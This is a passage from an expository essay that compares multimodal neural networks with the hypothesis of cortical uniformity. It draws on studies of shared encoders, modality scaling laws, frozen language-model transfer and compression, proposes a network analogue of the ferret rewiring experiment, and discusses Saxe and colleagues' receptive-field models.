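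Each token's position has coordinates for time, height and width. A square from a video frame uses all three, while a slice of sound uses only time and has zeros for the others, so sounds and frames share the same timeline. In four of the 28 layers, a frame and the sound of the same moment can exchange information. In the other 24, each frame and each short stretch of sound is processed in its own window, so much of the processing applies the same weights to both modalities without mixing them.

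Shen and colleagues also tried labeling each token with its modality. This brought no improvement, because the outputs of the two stems were already easy to tell apart. A trunk with no built-in distinction between images and sounds can therefore still learn to treat them differently.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared a shared encoder with two separate networks that had the advantage of earlier training. When the shared encoder started from random weights, it averaged only 1.3 points lower on six vision tests, with two thirds as many parameters. It also transcribed speech more accurately, getting 2.14 per cent of words wrong against 2.43 per cent.

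The final system's trunk starts from the weights of a small text model instead of random weights. With the text weights, the encoder scored 767 points out of 1,000 on reading text in images, compared with 636 after a random start. The random start did better on a test of spatial perception, by 53 to 43, and on eight of the 16 vision tests overall. Although the encoder's architecture makes few assumptions about modality, its starting weights give it an inductive bias that suits reading and seems to hinder spatial judgment.

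The training signal also favors text. The system outputs only text, and its early training consists largely of producing captions for images and transcripts for sound. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of multimodal models that likewise output only text and use images as context for predicting it. The loss in these models is computed only on text tokens, so an image changes the weights only by making some words easier to predict. Representing parts of a picture that the text never mentions does not reduce the loss.

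Learning from captions weakens the comparison with the cortex more than the stems do, because a ferret learns to see without them. If the ferret's visual cortex learns by predicting what the animal will see next, as Byrnes suggests for sensory areas, then a network that predicts words about pictures does a different task, even when pictures and words pass through the same weights.

### Two losses and many experts

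Tong and colleagues trained networks that have to produce images as well as text. For text they used the familiar loss, −log p for the next token. For images they used flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into a picture. Let z₀ be the numbers that represent a clean image and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. The researchers mix them in a proportion set by t,

z = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

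and the network has to estimate z₀ − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, and in training it counts three times as much as the text loss.

The network thus has a separate objective for each modality. Some earlier systems avoided this by converting images into a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens, which a network can predict one after another, like words. More recent designs have moved to separate losses. In this respect they are closer to Marblestone's picture of the brain, in which one learner optimizes several cost functions, than to a cortex with a single objective.

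Their standard network uses 1.5 billion parameters for each token, and the longer runs covered about a trillion tokens. The researchers started its trunk from random weights to isolate the effect of joint training. But the images first pass through SigLIP 2, a frozen vision network already trained on pictures and language, so much of the visual learning happened before the experiment began. When the researchers supplied raw squares of pixels instead, the network produced worse images, but its accuracy at answering questions about pictures fell only modestly.

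Inside each block, text and image tokens share the attention step and then pass through separate small networks. Tong and colleagues compared this arrangement with a fully shared block, which also worked, but less well. Separating the small networks lowered the perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly improved the quality of generated images. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and a value of 15 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

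A mixture-of-experts network learns how to divide its work. Each block has many small networks, called experts, instead of one, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Tong and colleagues trained a network with 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts, and each token used 16 of them. They added a loss term that encouraged even use of the experts, and they did not assign any expert to a modality.

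After training on a trillion tokens, the experts had still specialised, with most handling mainly text, fewer handling mainly images, and some handling both. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had more image and mixed experts. The experts divided much more by modality than by task, since producing an image and describing one used largely the same experts, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in every layer compared.

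The experts started with a uniform design and developed specialised roles. Someone who examined only the trained network might conclude that its designers had built a text system and a vision system. Specialised areas in an adult cortex are therefore weak evidence against a uniform learner, though this example doesn't explain differences that appear before birth, such as the boundary around fetal V1. Specialisation was also easy here, because image tokens came from a frozen vision network and were so different from word tokens that a router could separate them with very little learning.

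### How much data each modality needs

If one learner handled every modality equally well, one might expect the best balance between the size of a network and its amount of data to be the same for all of them. Tong and colleagues measured this balance by training networks of different sizes with the same total computation and finding the size that reached the lowest loss. As the computation C grows, the best size N and the best number of tokens D follow power laws,

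N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

In networks without experts, the best amount of training data grew as computation raised to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. With a hundred times as much computation, the best amount of text therefore rises about 11-fold and the best amount of image data about 18-fold. Extrapolating far beyond the sizes they trained, the researchers estimated that as networks grew from one billion parameters to one trillion, the need for image data would grow 51 times more than the need for text. In networks with experts, the exponents were closer, at 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision.

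*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis with rather different results. The networks also used experts, with 71 million to 3 billion parameters active per token, and took in images through a single input layer with no pre-trained vision network. The value of b was about 0.35 for language. For the multimodal loss, it rose from 0.314 to 0.378 as the researchers increased multimodal data from 10% to 30% of the amount of text.

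At the highest proportion, the multimodal loss favoured data slightly more than language did, which agrees with Tong and colleagues, but at the lowest it favoured data slightly less. The exponents for language alone differ by 0.24 between the two sets of networks with experts, far more than language and vision differ within either study. These numbers seem to depend heavily on the data, the input stages and how researchers measure loss. They support the claim that different modalities can make different demands on one learner, but it would be rash to treat them as fixed properties of sight and language.

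The different demands of the modalities count against the idea that a single set of proportions would suit them all, but not against a shared learning rule. An engineer can meet those demands by changing the size of a network or the amount of data it gets, and Byrnes similarly allows wiring and settings to vary from area to area in a uniform cortex.

### When pictures help with words

Tong and colleagues report that vision and language help each other, while Wu and colleagues report that adding images makes learning text less efficient. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from what each comparison holds fixed.

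Tong and colleagues trained every network on the same 520 billion tokens of text, and some of them on another 520 billion tokens of other material as well. Adding video without captions made perplexity on web text very slightly better than training on text alone. The result shows that the added video did not harm performance on text. But because those networks processed about twice as many tokens in total, it doesn't show whether using the extra computation for more text would have helped more.

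Wu and colleagues estimated how much total computation a network trained on both text and images needs to reach the same text loss as a network trained only on text. If the images had no effect on text loss, adding a tenth as many multimodal tokens as text tokens would increase the computation needed by 10 per cent.

| Multimodal tokens, relative to text | Extra computation if they had no effect on text | Extra computation estimated |
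|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.9% |

The multimodal data therefore did help with text, which is why the last column is lower than the middle one. But it helped less than the same computation would have done if it had gone into text, or the last column would contain no increase. Pictures are a benefit when they come in addition to the words and a cost when they come instead of them. (The estimates come from fitted curves, and the cheapest way to reach the target may require a different size of network.)

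The kind of data also matters. In the experiments of Tong and colleagues, images with captions produced the worst perplexity of any mixture, whereas video did no harm. The researchers suspected the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary web pages. They measured this difference for three sets of captions, and the two further from web text harmed the network's language more. Some of the apparent competition between vision and language may therefore come from the difference in writing style between captions and web text.

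The gain from separate small networks suggests that sharing capacity is another source of interference, but the effects on text were small. With a budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the joint network without experts did slightly better than a text-only one, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6. Adding experts, a small change in design, reversed the result, and the joint network did slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0.

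The benefits are clearer for particular skills than for text as a whole. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved the images that Tong and colleagues' networks generated, as expected, since each image had to match a written description. Their networks also answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This was true even when the other data was video without any text.

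Wu and colleagues found transfer in the opposite direction, from pictures to words. They kept the amount of text at 250 billion tokens and compared networks trained with and without another 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average scores on 16 text tests were much the same for both. But the multimodal networks did better on two kinds of spatial problem, finding a way through a maze and working out positions on a map, even though the problems contained no images. The advantage was slight in the smallest networks and grew with network size.

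That result bears most directly on whether images and words really share the trunk. If the weights merely held two separate networks, neither could improve the other's answers, so something the trunk learned from images was available when it processed words. However, the evidence comes from one benchmark, and the multimodal data included text about the images, so the networks may have learned some of their spatial skill from extra descriptions of space rather than from the images.

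### The brain's own input stages

The networks differ in how much each modality keeps to itself.

| Network | Specific to a modality | Shared | What the loss scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaegle and colleagues | Position encoding, augmentation, some settings | Architecture and learning rule | Category labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token-making and output stages | Frozen trunk weights | Depends on the task |
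| Shen and colleagues | Thin stems and output stages | Trunk weights for images and sound | Text |
| Tong and colleagues, standard network | Frozen vision network, small networks in each block | Attention weights | Text and images, by different formulas |
| Wu and colleagues | An input layer for images | Most of the network | Separate language and multimodal losses |

None of the systems in the table is modality-agnostic from end to end. A sceptic can fairly object that engineers have moved the specialised knowledge to the network's input and output stages and then called the part in between general.

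The brain also has specialised input stages, including its sense organs and the separate visual and auditory parts of the thalamus. The cochlea separates sound by frequency, much as a spectrogram does. The rewired ferrets still had retinas to convert light into neural signals, so A1 did not have to learn to do this. Mountcastle and Hawkins claimed that areas of cortex resemble each other, but neither supposed that sense organs are interchangeable. A network with separate stems for images and sound is therefore a reasonable counterpart to a general cortex with different sense organs.

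Jaegle and colleagues compare position encodings to labelled lines, the arrangement in which a nerve signal's meaning depends on which fibre carries it. A cell in V1, for example, receives signals from one small region of the retina because of where its incoming fibres begin. In the rewired ferrets, a chemical gradient in the auditory thalamus probably produced some of the order in these connections. Supplying the cortex with an orderly map is similar to attaching coordinates to pixels, and the Perceiver with learned positions worked with less help of this kind.

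The objection still holds when the specialised part does most of the learning. The stems of Youtu-Parsing-Omni are small, and the input layer that Wu and colleagues used for images is simpler still. SigLIP 2, by contrast, is a large trained network, so a trunk that receives its output starts with many of the hard problems of vision already solved. The closest biological equivalent would be a cortex that received representations of objects from the thalamus instead of patterns of light. An argument from networks to the cortex should rely on designs that start from something close to pixels.

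The hypothesis that the cortex is uniform does not require V1 and A1 to have the same synaptic strengths, so separate Perceivers, each with its own weights for its own kind of data, are already a fair counterpart to it. A single trunk that handles images and sound with the same weights shares more than the hypothesis requires. If engineers found that separate trunks worked better, a uniform cortex would be no less likely.

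## What corresponds to rewiring in an artificial network

Separately trained Perceivers are a poor counterpart to a rewired ferret. An engineer who wants a network to recognise sounds trains it on sound from the start and adjusts its settings until it does well. The ferrets' A1, in contrast, already had the genes and connections of an auditory area when it began receiving signals from the eyes.

### Matching the cases

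To copy the surgery, an engineer would choose settings for the trunk that suit sound, leave its weights random, attach an input stage for images and train the whole network on images. The settings include the number of layers, how many tokens each token may draw on, the form of the position encoding and the learning rate (the size of gradient descent's steps). Starting with random weights follows Byrnes's view that A1 is useless before it learns. Makin and Krakauer would presumably want the trunk to start with weights that can already do something with sound. People who disagree about the cortex will therefore disagree about which network experiment is right.

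When an adult loses a sense, the cortex has already learned, so the closest network experiment is to change the input to a trained trunk. Makin and Krakauer describe a critical period as a time when input shapes a circuit unusually easily, because the inhibitory circuits and synaptic pruning that later limit change have not matured. To match the adult cortex, the trained trunk should therefore keep learning, but more slowly than before. Freezing it completely is an extreme case that corresponds to a cortex in which no synapse can change.

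| In the animal | Nearest network experiment | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring at birth | Attach a vision input stage to an untrained trunk with settings chosen for sound, then train everything | Whether a design for one modality can learn another |
| Blindness or deafness from birth | Train a trunk that never gets its intended input but exchanges tokens with other trunks | Whether signals from elsewhere can give it a use |
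| Loss of a sense in adulthood | Change the input of a trained trunk and let it learn slowly | Whether weights learned from one modality help or hinder with another |
| Normal V1 and A1 | Train separate transformers on images and sound | Whether one design and learning rule can handle both |

Most of the relevant experiments belong in the third row or are extreme versions of it, because researchers can easily obtain a trained language model and give it inputs other than language.

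### A frozen language model and small photographs

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention layers of GPT-2, a language model trained on text, and the small networks that follow them. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position encodings and the weights that rescale activity between layers, which came to about 106,000 weights out of 124 million. Patches of a photograph could therefore exchange information only through queries, keys and values computed with weights learned from text.

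The frozen models seemed to do about as well as fully trained transformers on the seven tasks the researchers tried, which included naming objects in photographs, working out nested lists of operations and classifying proteins by how they fold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the frozen model scored 72.1 per cent and the fully trained one 70.3. But the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained one only three, because the researchers had found deeper networks hard to train on so little data. A frozen model with 12 layers scored 68.2 per cent.

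To see how much of that came from language, Lu and colleagues also froze a 12-layer network with random weights and trained the same few parts around it. It scored 61.7 per cent, where guessing would score 10. The random trunk mixes the tokens in many fixed ways, and the trained parts can use whichever mixtures help. This score required no learning in the trunk, so only the remaining 6.5 points can be due to the text-trained weights.

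The architecture also matters. A frozen recurrent network with random weights scored 34.4 per cent on the same photographs, and a deeper version with two features of transformers scored 43.5 per cent.

Another control used random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. On the list problems, these recovered about three quarters of the advantage that the text-trained weights had over ordinary random ones, so most of that advantage came from the scale of the weights and not from anything specific to language. On CIFAR-10, they scored 56.5 per cent, which was worse than ordinary random weights, so the text-trained weights must have contributed something more than scale there.

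### What changed with the learning rate

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the seven tasks. Lu and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.001 for almost everything, and at slightly higher rates the performance of unfrozen networks collapsed. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for every kind of network, picked the best using separate validation data, and repeated each run from three random starts. They also fixed the list task, because the original program had cut long problems short and dropped the closing brackets, which made those problems impossible to solve.

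The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the photographs are greyscale and each pixel is a separate token, so the network gets very little information about their layout.

| Trunk | Lists | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
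| Random, then trained on the task | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained, then trained on the task | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

In the rerun, freezing the trunk made every result worse, which reversed the most striking claim of the first study. The control, a frozen random trunk, had scored 91.7 per cent on digits in the first study, well behind the text-trained trunk, but in the rerun the gap was half a point.

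The first two rows show whether learned weights transfer. On CIFAR-10, replacing random frozen weights with text-trained ones added 4.5 points. The first and third rows show a gain of 16 points when the learning procedure can change the trunk. These results measure different kinds of generality, because a learning procedure might work on any modality and still produce weights that are useless outside the modality they came from.

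Cortical uniformity requires only that cortical areas share a general learning procedure, and the newborn ferrets' A1 had no auditory experience to transfer. Evidence that a language model's trained weights help with images is therefore only indirectly relevant to the ferrets. It is more relevant to adults who lose a sense, because their cortex contains the results of earlier learning.

### Pictures and speech as if they were text

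Compression provides a test that requires no training of new parts. If a model gives probability p to the next symbol, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that symbol. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit. A byte with probability 1/256 takes eight bits, the same as its uncompressed size. This code length is, up to a constant factor, the loss that language models minimise, so a model that compresses pictures well has a low loss on pictures.

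Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this test to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They cut greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from photographs, laid the rows end to end and turned each pixel into a text character. They treated short stretches of speech the same way. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

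| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| PNG, designed for images | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| LZMA2, a general-purpose program | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, but they would not change the ranking. The results leave out the size of the model, which takes up about 140 times as much space as the data it compressed. This makes Chinchilla useless as a practical compressor but does not affect the question of transfer.

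The small transformer more than doubled the size of the data. It had learned to put nearly all its probability on sequences that look like Wikipedia, so each pixel that broke the pattern took many bits to encode. Chinchilla avoided this with fixed weights, and its predictions improved over each 2,048-byte piece. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a network adapts to the sequence in front of it by changing its activity but not its weights. If they are right, training on text had produced a second learning process inside the trunk, and that process also worked on pixels. An adult cortex with a similar ability could handle some unfamiliar input without changing any synapses, and an experimenter might mistake this for reorganisation.

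Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) later asked, in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, whether small models would transfer if trained on much more data. They trained transformers with up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these. The models read raw bytes, with no tokenizer, and the researchers added each model's size to the size of its compressed output.

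The models compressed data well in any modality they had trained on. The best results were 49 per cent of the original size for sound, compared with 54 for FLAC, and 29 per cent for images, compared with 43 for PNG. A model trained equally on all three modalities did almost as well on each as a model trained on that modality alone. But the models could not beat standard compressors on a modality missing from their training, and data from one modality did not make up for a lack of data from another. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than models trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus 82.5 gigabytes of images or sound.

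This result separates the two kinds of generality most clearly. One architecture, learning rule and loss worked for all three modalities, but the learned weights were of little use outside the modalities they were trained on. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusion to the model sizes and data they tested. Chinchilla is about 3,500 times larger than their biggest models and was trained on different text, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether size alone explains the difference.

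### Results from 2025 and 2026

Like Rothermel and colleagues, Luo and Shen (2026) found in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* that text-trained weights can be a good starting point for vision. They gave language models a new input layer for image patches and trained them to classify images. GPT-2 scored 87.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 when it started from text-trained weights and 86.0 per cent when it started from random ones. On ImageNet, which is much larger, the scores were 68.8 and 66.5 per cent.

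Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, seemed to benefit far more from text training. Its score on CIFAR-100 rose from 49.3 to 64.7 per cent. But from a random start it had done worse than the smaller GPT-2, which scored 58.0. It had fitted 99.7 per cent of its training images and generalised badly, so much of the 15-point gain may come from reduced overfitting in a network that was too big for the data. On ImageNet the gain was 3.7 points. Luo and Shen trained both versions under identical conditions, but the earlier problem with learning rates makes this less reassuring, since random and text-trained weights may need different rates.

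They also found that updating only some of the layers sometimes worked better than updating all of them. This qualifies the 2021 advice to train every layer and partly restores the idea that some text-trained layers are useful for images without further training.

In one method especially relevant to rewired tissue, they first trained networks on images with random labels, so the training signal contained no information about what the images showed. Their theory, which covers a simplified case, predicts that the first layer's weights will still line up with the main ways the images vary. To test the method, they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, training on random labels before the real task improved the classifier's accuracy by 11.5 points without text-trained weights and by 19.6 with them. A trunk can apparently adapt to a new kind of input even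 when the error signal is meaningless. Similarly, the orientation map in A1 seems not to have needed a training signal designed for vision.

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, offer a reason why weights might transfer at all. Pictures and text depend partly on the same facts about the world. Suppose one such fact is a single number, and that the pictures alone would let a learner estimate it with variance v₁ and the text alone with variance v₂. With both, the variance is

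1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If each variance is 4, the combined variance is 2, even if none of the text describes any of the pictures. The proof assumes that the relationships are linear and that the learner already knows how each modality reflects the shared facts. The second assumption is a strong one, because discovering how each modality reflects those facts is most of what a network has to do. In the paper's experiments, though, networks that shared weights between images and unmatched text did improve on images. The paper also reports successful transfer when vision models started with a language model's weights.

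The control with random weights is still necessary. *Prior-Fitted and Frozen Scorers for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) used a transformer to score how well data from different modalities belong together. With its weights random and frozen, the transformer was competitive with well-tuned alternatives on three of four datasets. Someone who tested only a trained transformer on those three might have credited training for results that the architecture could nearly produce without it.

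### Three tests of the match with biology

If learning from one modality closed a sensitive period in a network, text-trained GPT-2 should have learned pictures less well than a fresh network. In the rerun by Rothermel and colleagues, it did as well as the fresh network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and better when it received the images pixel by pixel. However, the researchers could choose a new learning rate for the new task, which is like releasing the brakes on plasticity in an adult cortex. Their result suggests that earlier learning does not necessarily make a trunk worse at learning a new modality. It does not show how a trunk would do if its learning rate had dropped and stayed low.

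The rewired ferrets had a coarser orientation map and poorer acuity than normal animals. Networks show a similar disadvantage when they process a modality they were not trained on, but most of the evidence comes from networks that had finished training before the switch, whereas the ferrets were rewired as newborns. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, a frozen trunk trained on images scored 72.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, four points more than one trained on text, though the two trunks differed slightly in design.

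The best evidence for the newborn case is indirect. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues varied the size of a model's context window, shrinking the model as the window grew to keep the computation about the same. Performance was best with windows of 2,048 bytes or fewer for text and 8,192 bytes for images. A trunk with settings chosen for text would therefore probably handle images somewhat worse than one designed for them, even if both began with random weights. Poor vision through A1 could have a similar cause, unless poor input from the retina already explains it.

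The networks differ most from the ferrets in their input stages. The ferrets kept their retinas, whereas Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-2's input layer with a new one that learned to convert raw pixels. Delétang and colleagues kept the language model's input stage and fed it images encoded as characters. This resembles the device that gave people sensory feedback through the tongue more closely than it resembles rewiring, because that device also used an existing input channel to deliver a new kind of information.

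Cortex and artificial networks also differ in what happens to the original modality when a new one is added. In the rewired ferrets, visual input compromised A1's remaining auditory function. Engineers can avoid this completely. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a system that adds sound to a frozen model for text, images and video. The first version used a connector with 16.4 million parameters, trained in five hours on a graphics processor. The second adds components inside the layers that switch on only for sound, so the outputs for the other modalities stay identical to the last bit. Living cortex cannot keep an exact copy of its old synapses while it learns, so such systems do not show how an animal would gain a sense.

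### A ferret experiment for networks

None of these studies reproduces the surgery, but engineers could do so with standard components. They would tune the settings of one trunk on sound recordings and another on video, then keep the settings and discard the weights. Fixed filters would stand in for the retina and cochlea, and a small relay stage with settings chosen for sound would stand in for the auditory thalamus.

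Because von Melchner and her colleagues rewired only one side of the brain, the network would need three trunks. A vision trunk would receive the left half of each video frame, and a sound trunk would receive the soundtrack. A second sound trunk, the rewired one, would receive the right half of the frame through the auditory relay. All three would start with random weights and learn to predict their next input. They would also exchange tokens, so that an object moving across the frame could link activity in the vision and rewired trunks.

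The engineers would then freeze the three trunks and train an output stage, which applies the same weights to each, to give one response to flashes on the left and another to sounds. They would test the network with a flash on the right. If the rewired trunk represented flashes as the vision trunk does, the network should give the response for light, as the ferrets did. Without the earlier exchange of tokens, the two trunks might represent the same flash in unrelated ways, and the network could fail even if the rewired trunk had learned to process visual input well.

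For the lesion control, the engineers would replace the rewired trunk's output with its average over many inputs. This removes the information without sending the output stage a signal unlike any it has received before. The network should stop responding to flashes on the right but still respond to sounds. They could also include a weak connection from the right half of the frame to the vision trunk, to imitate whatever was left of the ferrets' normal visual route. Cutting that connection should make little difference.

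Removing a frozen random trunk would reveal a weakness in the lesion control. In experiments by Rothermel and colleagues, a network with such a trunk reached 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. Without the trunk, accuracy would fall to about 10 per cent, because the pixels have no other way to reach the output. A lesion can therefore show that a signal passes through tissue and that the animal depends on it, but not that the tissue has learned to do anything with the signal. This supports Makin and Krakauer's caution about the ferrets' behaviour. The biological version of the random control would be to prevent synapses in A1 from changing while visual signals arrive, and then test the animal's sight.

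The engineers should therefore run the experiment with at least four kinds of trunk in the rewired position:

- a sound trunk that starts random and learns;
- the same trunk, random and frozen;
- a vision trunk, to show the best result they could expect;
- a sound trunk that learns from sound for a while before the switch.

Researchers would need to tune the learning rate for each kind and repeat every run from several random starts. For the last kind, they could make the switch at different points in training, restarting the learning rate in some runs and letting it keep falling in others. Saxe and colleagues have simulated some simpler cases of altered rearing.

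The engineers should also test whether each trunk can tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, a test the ferrets never took. If the sound trunk that could still learn came close to the vision trunk and the frozen one did not, settings chosen for sound would not greatly hinder learning vision. If the sound trunk that could still learn fell well short but improved when each token could draw on more of the picture, the settings would explain the shortfall. If a late switch did harm only when the learning rate had already fallen, the sensitive period would come from the lower learning rate, not from what the trunk had learned before.

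## Whether similar results imply a similar algorithm

Engineers who built a network version of the ferret experiment would know which learning rule each trunk used because they would have written it, but neuroscientists have to infer the cortex's rule from what the cortex has become after learning. In 2011, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues in Andrew Ng's group at Stanford University tried to do this for sight, hearing and touch. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, they asked whether one algorithm could reproduce how neurons respond in the primary cortical areas for all three senses, both in normal animals and in animals whose senses had received unusual input.

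### Five algorithms and three senses

The researchers compared receptive fields, which are the patterns of light, sound or pressure that excite or suppress a neuron. They modelled each sense in the same three stages. The first stands in for the sense organ and turns the raw input into numbers. The second is a crude substitute for everything between the sense organ and the cortex. It "whitens" the numbers, which means it removes the correlations between them and gives them equal variance. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same brightness, and whitening removes this repetition. The third stage represents the cortex and runs a learning algorithm that gets no labels.

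Saxe and colleagues tried five algorithms in the third stage. One was sparse coding, which describes each input x as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and looks for the patterns and amounts that minimise

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term grows when the description loses information, and the second grows when it uses many patterns at once. Independent component analysis looks for patterns whose amounts are as independent as possible. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained by backpropagation to reproduce its input through units that are mostly inactive. A restricted Boltzmann machine learns which inputs are probable. K-means sorts the inputs into clusters and keeps the average of each.

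The algorithms learned from patches of ten greyscale photographs of outdoor scenes for vision, and from a mixture of speech and natural sounds for hearing. No suitable data existed for touch, so the researchers made their own. Volunteers in blue latex gloves picked up objects dusted with white powder, which left marks on the gloves at the points of contact. They used the same types of grip, in the same proportions, as macaques observed in semi-free conditions. Each grasp took about four minutes to record, so the full set of 1,248 took more than 80 hours.

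| Area | What the models reproduced | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small receptive fields tuned to angle, with roughly the right length, proportions and sharpness of tuning | Cells that respond to a single blob, the right fineness of detail, and the full variety of shapes |
| A1 | Wider frequency bands at higher pitches, and the right mix of preferences for rising and falling sounds | Neurons that prefer sounds changing at a moderate rate (the models preferred slow changes) |
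| Primary touch area | Receptive fields limited to one finger and larger on the palm, with the right balance of excitation and inhibition | Responses over time, which the powder could not record |

All five algorithms had broadly the same successes and failures. The touch data did not guarantee this, since principal component analysis typically produced patterns that covered several fingers. This standard method finds the directions in which data vary most but does not look for sparse descriptions.

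The fits probably look a little better than they should, because the researchers trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings that best matched each sense. As a check, they chose settings for one sense and tried them on the other two. The fits became slightly worse, but the models still reproduced the same features.

They then simulated three animal experiments. In the first, kittens wore goggles that let through mostly one orientation, and an unusually large share of their V1 cells came to prefer it. In the second, rats grew up hearing a pulsing tone, and the part of A1 tuned to that pitch expanded. All five algorithms reproduced both effects when the researchers altered the photographs and sounds in the same way.

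In the third experiment, surgeons had joined the middle and ring fingers of adult owl monkeys, and many neurons in the touch area developed receptive fields covering both fingers. Saxe and colleagues joined the same two fingers of their gloves and recorded another 782 grips. Again, all five algorithms learned receptive fields that covered both fingers. Unlike the monkeys' receptive fields, these usually had a gap along the join, probably because the seam in the glove was set back and rarely touched the powder.

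### One algorithm or several

These results show that one algorithm can produce neurons like those of V1, A1 or the touch area, depending on its input. The cortex could therefore use one algorithm, and Saxe and colleagues suggest that this may explain both the rewired ferrets and hamsters whose touch cortex, after similar surgery, responded to light much as V1 does. But the objection to Cannell's "computational proof" applies here too. Five algorithms gave the same results, so the match with the cortex cannot single one out. The five include an autoencoder, which learned by backpropagation, and K-means, which did not, so the receptive fields do not show whether the cortex uses backpropagation either.

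Saxe and colleagues think the five algorithms give similar results because they all look for sparse descriptions that keep most of the information in the input. They suggest that different cortical areas could likewise change in similar ways through different biological mechanisms. Slides titled *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience* quote Greg Wayne, a co-author of Marblestone's 2016 paper, as saying more generally that in neural networks, function "only weakly relates to structure", and that a trained network's cost function predicts its computation better than its connections do. If he is right, a resemblance between cortex and a network is better evidence of what both optimise than of how they do it.

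The simulations of unusual input help distinguish learning from evolution. An algorithm that reproduces a normal adult's V1 might be reproducing the results of evolution, not of learning within one lifetime. Evolution could not have prepared kittens for goggles, so those results suggest learning. Makin and Krakauer could still answer that the goggles and the tone strengthened existing responses. This is harder to argue for the joined fingers, because receptive fields in this area normally stop at the edge of one finger, though weak inputs from the neighbouring finger might already have existed. The monkeys were also adults with years of experience of separate fingers, whereas the models learned only from the joined gloves.

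The study also covers only a small part of what the cortex does. It models the simplest part of the neurons' responses, in three areas close to the senses. Learning an efficient code for sensory input is one of the ten computations that Marcus, Marblestone and Dean listed. Byrnes believes that every connection carrying signals up through the cortex recodes them sparsely. If so, the result would apply much more widely, but Saxe and colleagues did not test this.

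Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, asked whether the regular structure of the cortex implies a single algorithm. *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), which Dean co-wrote, reported that there was still no consensus on whether one standard circuit exists, either anatomically or functionally. In *Survey on cortical uniformity*, Sevilla and Villalobos asked a small group of experts a related question. All of them chose the answer that even a rough understanding of the neocortex would require studying each area in depth. The only other option was that studying one area would give an almost complete picture of the rest, so any experts with views in between had to choose an extreme.

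### Why so many methods work

If five algorithms can do the same job, general learners may be common. This seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that all learners do equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner has studied some examples and must answer yes or no for m new inputs. There are 2ᵐ possible sets of correct answers, and exactly half of them have "yes" for any given input. Whatever the learner answers, it will be right half the time on average across these sets, the same as tossing a coin.

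In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that this average is mostly irrelevant to the problems people face. Almost all of the 2ᵐ sets of answers have no pattern. With 1,000 inputs, for example, fewer than one set in 10³⁰ has a description shorter than 900 bits. Real problems come mostly from this tiny minority, because the world that produces the data has regularities. Objects stay in one piece, sounds and surfaces usually change gradually, and large things consist of smaller parts that recur elsewhere. A learner biased towards simple patterns can use these regularities in many modalities. The same bias gives it poor results on problems that have no pattern, but hardly anyone needs to solve those.

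Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data into images and found that convolutional networks designed for photographs could learn from them well enough to guarantee better-than-chance accuracy on new examples. They also found that language models assign higher probability to sequences with short descriptions, even when the models' weights are random. Generality doesn't depend on attention either, since AlphaGo Zero evaluated Go positions with a convolutional network, which engineers had developed for images.

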